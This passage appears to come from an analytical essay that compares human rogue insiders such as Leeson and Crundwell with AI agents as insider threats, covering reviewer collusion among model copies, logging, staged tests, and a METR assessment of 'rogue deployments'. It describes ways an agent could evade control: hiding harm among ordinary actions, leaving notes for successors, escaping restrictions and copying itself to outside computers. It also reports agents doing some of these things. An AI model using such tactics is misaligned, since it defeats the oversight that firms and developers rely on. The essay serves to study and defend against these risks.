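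A firm may run thousands of copies of one model, and they may all be willing to deceive it in the same way. That would defeat the common control of having a second person review each trade. Suppose that 1% of Harbour's employees would approve a false trade. If Harbour picks reviewers at random, a dishonest trader gets a dishonest reviewer only once in 100 times. But if an AI agent made the trade and a copy of the same model reviews it, the reviewer may be dishonest every time. Martin and Mercer suggest using models from different companies to check one another, which should help unless those models have the same weakness.

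Copies also make a scheme more fragile, because catching one copy can expose the rest. Half of the frauds in ACFE's survey ended within about a year. If ten copies each ran a separate scheme with the same odds, the chance that all ten would survive the year would be (1/2)^10, or about 0.1%. After finding one, the firm would know to examine the other nine. Redwood Research notes that catching one human spy, by contrast, may not lead to the others.

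This calculation assumes that each scheme's risk of being caught is independent of the others. If all ten copies use the same trick and the firm's checks cannot detect it, the firm will miss all ten. Running more copies therefore makes long concealment harder if the checks vary, but easier if every check has the same weakness. A firm could improve its chances of detection by changing its checks without warning.

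### Logs and tests

Firms can record much more of an agent's work than of an employee's. Redwood Research writes that AI systems cannot take actions their developer does not know about, but this is true only if someone reads the logs. OpenAI's staff took two weeks to notice notes its agents were leaving for one another. Logs make long concealment harder when the agent cannot alter them and when software or people examine enough of them. Some records also do not depend on what agents write about themselves. For example, American Banker reports that a firewall at the Chinese company Alibaba flagged rule violations by servers running new agents.

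Redwood Research expects that a scheming AI could hide a few harmful actions among a huge number of ordinary ones, or spread the harm thinly over many actions.

A firm's power to test an agent may be the largest difference from a human insider. It can stage a chance to steal, record what the agent does, erase the agent's memory and try again. If a model would misuse its access in one of every 1,000 such situations, then 3,000 staged attempts would have a 95% chance of catching it at least once:

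1 − 0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.95

Once a staged situation has drawn out misconduct, the firm could repeat it with small changes to find the cause. Investigators could not rerun Leeson's case to learn what he would have done if auditors had come in the middle of the month. Being able to repeat tests makes long concealment much harder, unless the model recognises them. The tests also have to resemble the real temptation, and it would be difficult to fake the history of an account that an agent had kept for a year.

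A developer can retrain its model, but a firm that rents the model can usually only change its instructions and permissions or switch to another supplier. Replacing agents regularly, as McCallum suggests, would interrupt a scheme that existed only in one agent's memory. It would fail if the agent had left notes for its successors, as OpenAI's agents did, or if the new copy came up with the same scheme from the same records. Crundwell's substitute exposed her by asking for every bank statement, and a replacement agent would need instructions to make a similar check.

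Each change to an AI system also brings a new risk. Martin and Mercer note that most known human insiders turned against their organisation after joining it, and that an AI system's behaviour may change after deployment when it receives new data or developers revise its instructions. An agent that a firm tested thoroughly in January may therefore behave differently by June.

### Whether an insider needs a home society

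Cortés and Pizarro had the support of a home society. An AI system inside a firm might not need that support, because the firm would supply money, equipment and a reputation that helps it gain access. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in an interview that an AI that had escaped from its developer would start with no money and perhaps enough computing power for ten copies of itself, while inside the data centre there might be enough for 100,000. He therefore worries more about what an AI could do before it escapes.

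The human cases can also support the opposite conclusion. None of the five insiders gained control of the firm they exploited. They could use its resources only while it kept paying, and they lost that access when it collapsed or learned what they had done. Société Générale sold Kerviel's whole trading position within days of finding it.

The recorded cases fit this pessimistic view of the insider's position better, but partly because of how they came to light. An insider who took over his employer would probably not be listed as a rogue trader, because he might be remembered as its chairman, and historians might call his methods ruthless instead of fraudulent. Still, shareholders and regulators have to know who runs a large bank, so it would be difficult to take one over without any record of it. The cases missing from the record are more likely to be successful thefts than secret takeovers.

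The insiders' modest aims are a better reason for caution. Leeson wanted to hide his losses and keep his reputation, Adoboli wanted to make profits for UBS, and Crundwell wanted horses. None of them is known to have tried to take control of their employer, so the fact that they didn't is little evidence about whether they could have. Their success in spending their employers' money is equally weak evidence, since Crundwell ran Dixon's finances for almost thirty years and the mayor could still hand her over to the authorities.

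Cooperation among copies strengthens the argument that a host could replace a home society. A human insider who needs help must approach somebody who might report him. Copies of one model might share an aim without recruiting, and 100,000 of them could do far more than one trader. OpenAI's agents cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face, although only to pass a test. Having many copies would help a scheme grow, but would not protect it if the firm switched them all off at once.

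A firm that relies heavily on AI may find it hard to suspend its models while it investigates an alarm. Anthropic is now developing AI about twice as fast as a year ago, according to a METR analysis reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The estimate is uncertain, ranging from about 1.3 to 3 times, and METR thought AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the increase, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A company that owed half its pace to AI would lose that half whenever it suspended its models.

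This dependence still appears limited. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, though it thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. OpenAI stopped a training run in September after an agent got past its internet restrictions, which suggests that AI companies can still accept the losses from stopping one.

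The human cases could eventually become misleading as firms rely more on AI systems. All five insiders worked for organisations that could do without them the next day. A firm could not drop its AI systems that quickly if they also wrote the monitoring software and investigated the alarms.

### Staying hidden and surviving discovery

An undetected insider gets constant help from the firm it exploits. Suppose Harbour spends $5 million a year on computing, and an agent diverts 2% of it, or $100,000, to its own purpose. Harbour's staff pay the bill, repair the machines and renew the passwords, so the agent needs no money and only has to describe the $100,000 in a way that nobody questions.

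Once Harbour finds out, its staff can cancel the passwords and shut down the machines within minutes. To carry on, the agent would need another source of $100,000 a year, computers that Harbour could not reach, suppliers willing to deal with it after Harbour had warned them, and some way to avoid the police. The people it had depended on, who would have stopped it earlier if they had known, would now be working against it.

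An insider could prepare by moving resources out in advance, but would have to conceal every transfer. Crundwell concealed hers for two decades, and the authorities still sold her horses after she was caught. An AI system that copied itself to outside computers would have one advantage over her, because the firm might not find every copy, but it would still need to pay for those computers.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, part of the evidence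 came from a tester who spent three weeks inside Anthropic imagining that he was a hostile version of its model Claude. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter from Secure AI Now that campaigns for regulation, accepts that the agents lacked the judgement and reliability to withstand a serious investigation.

METR had unusually good access, but the companies could redact private information or withdraw without anyone announcing it. METR also admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor central to its assessment. The larger problem is that the assessment describes early 2026, when METR found that agents could start a rogue deployment but not defend it. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and developers have released much stronger models since March. METR planned to repeat the exercise late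 in the year.
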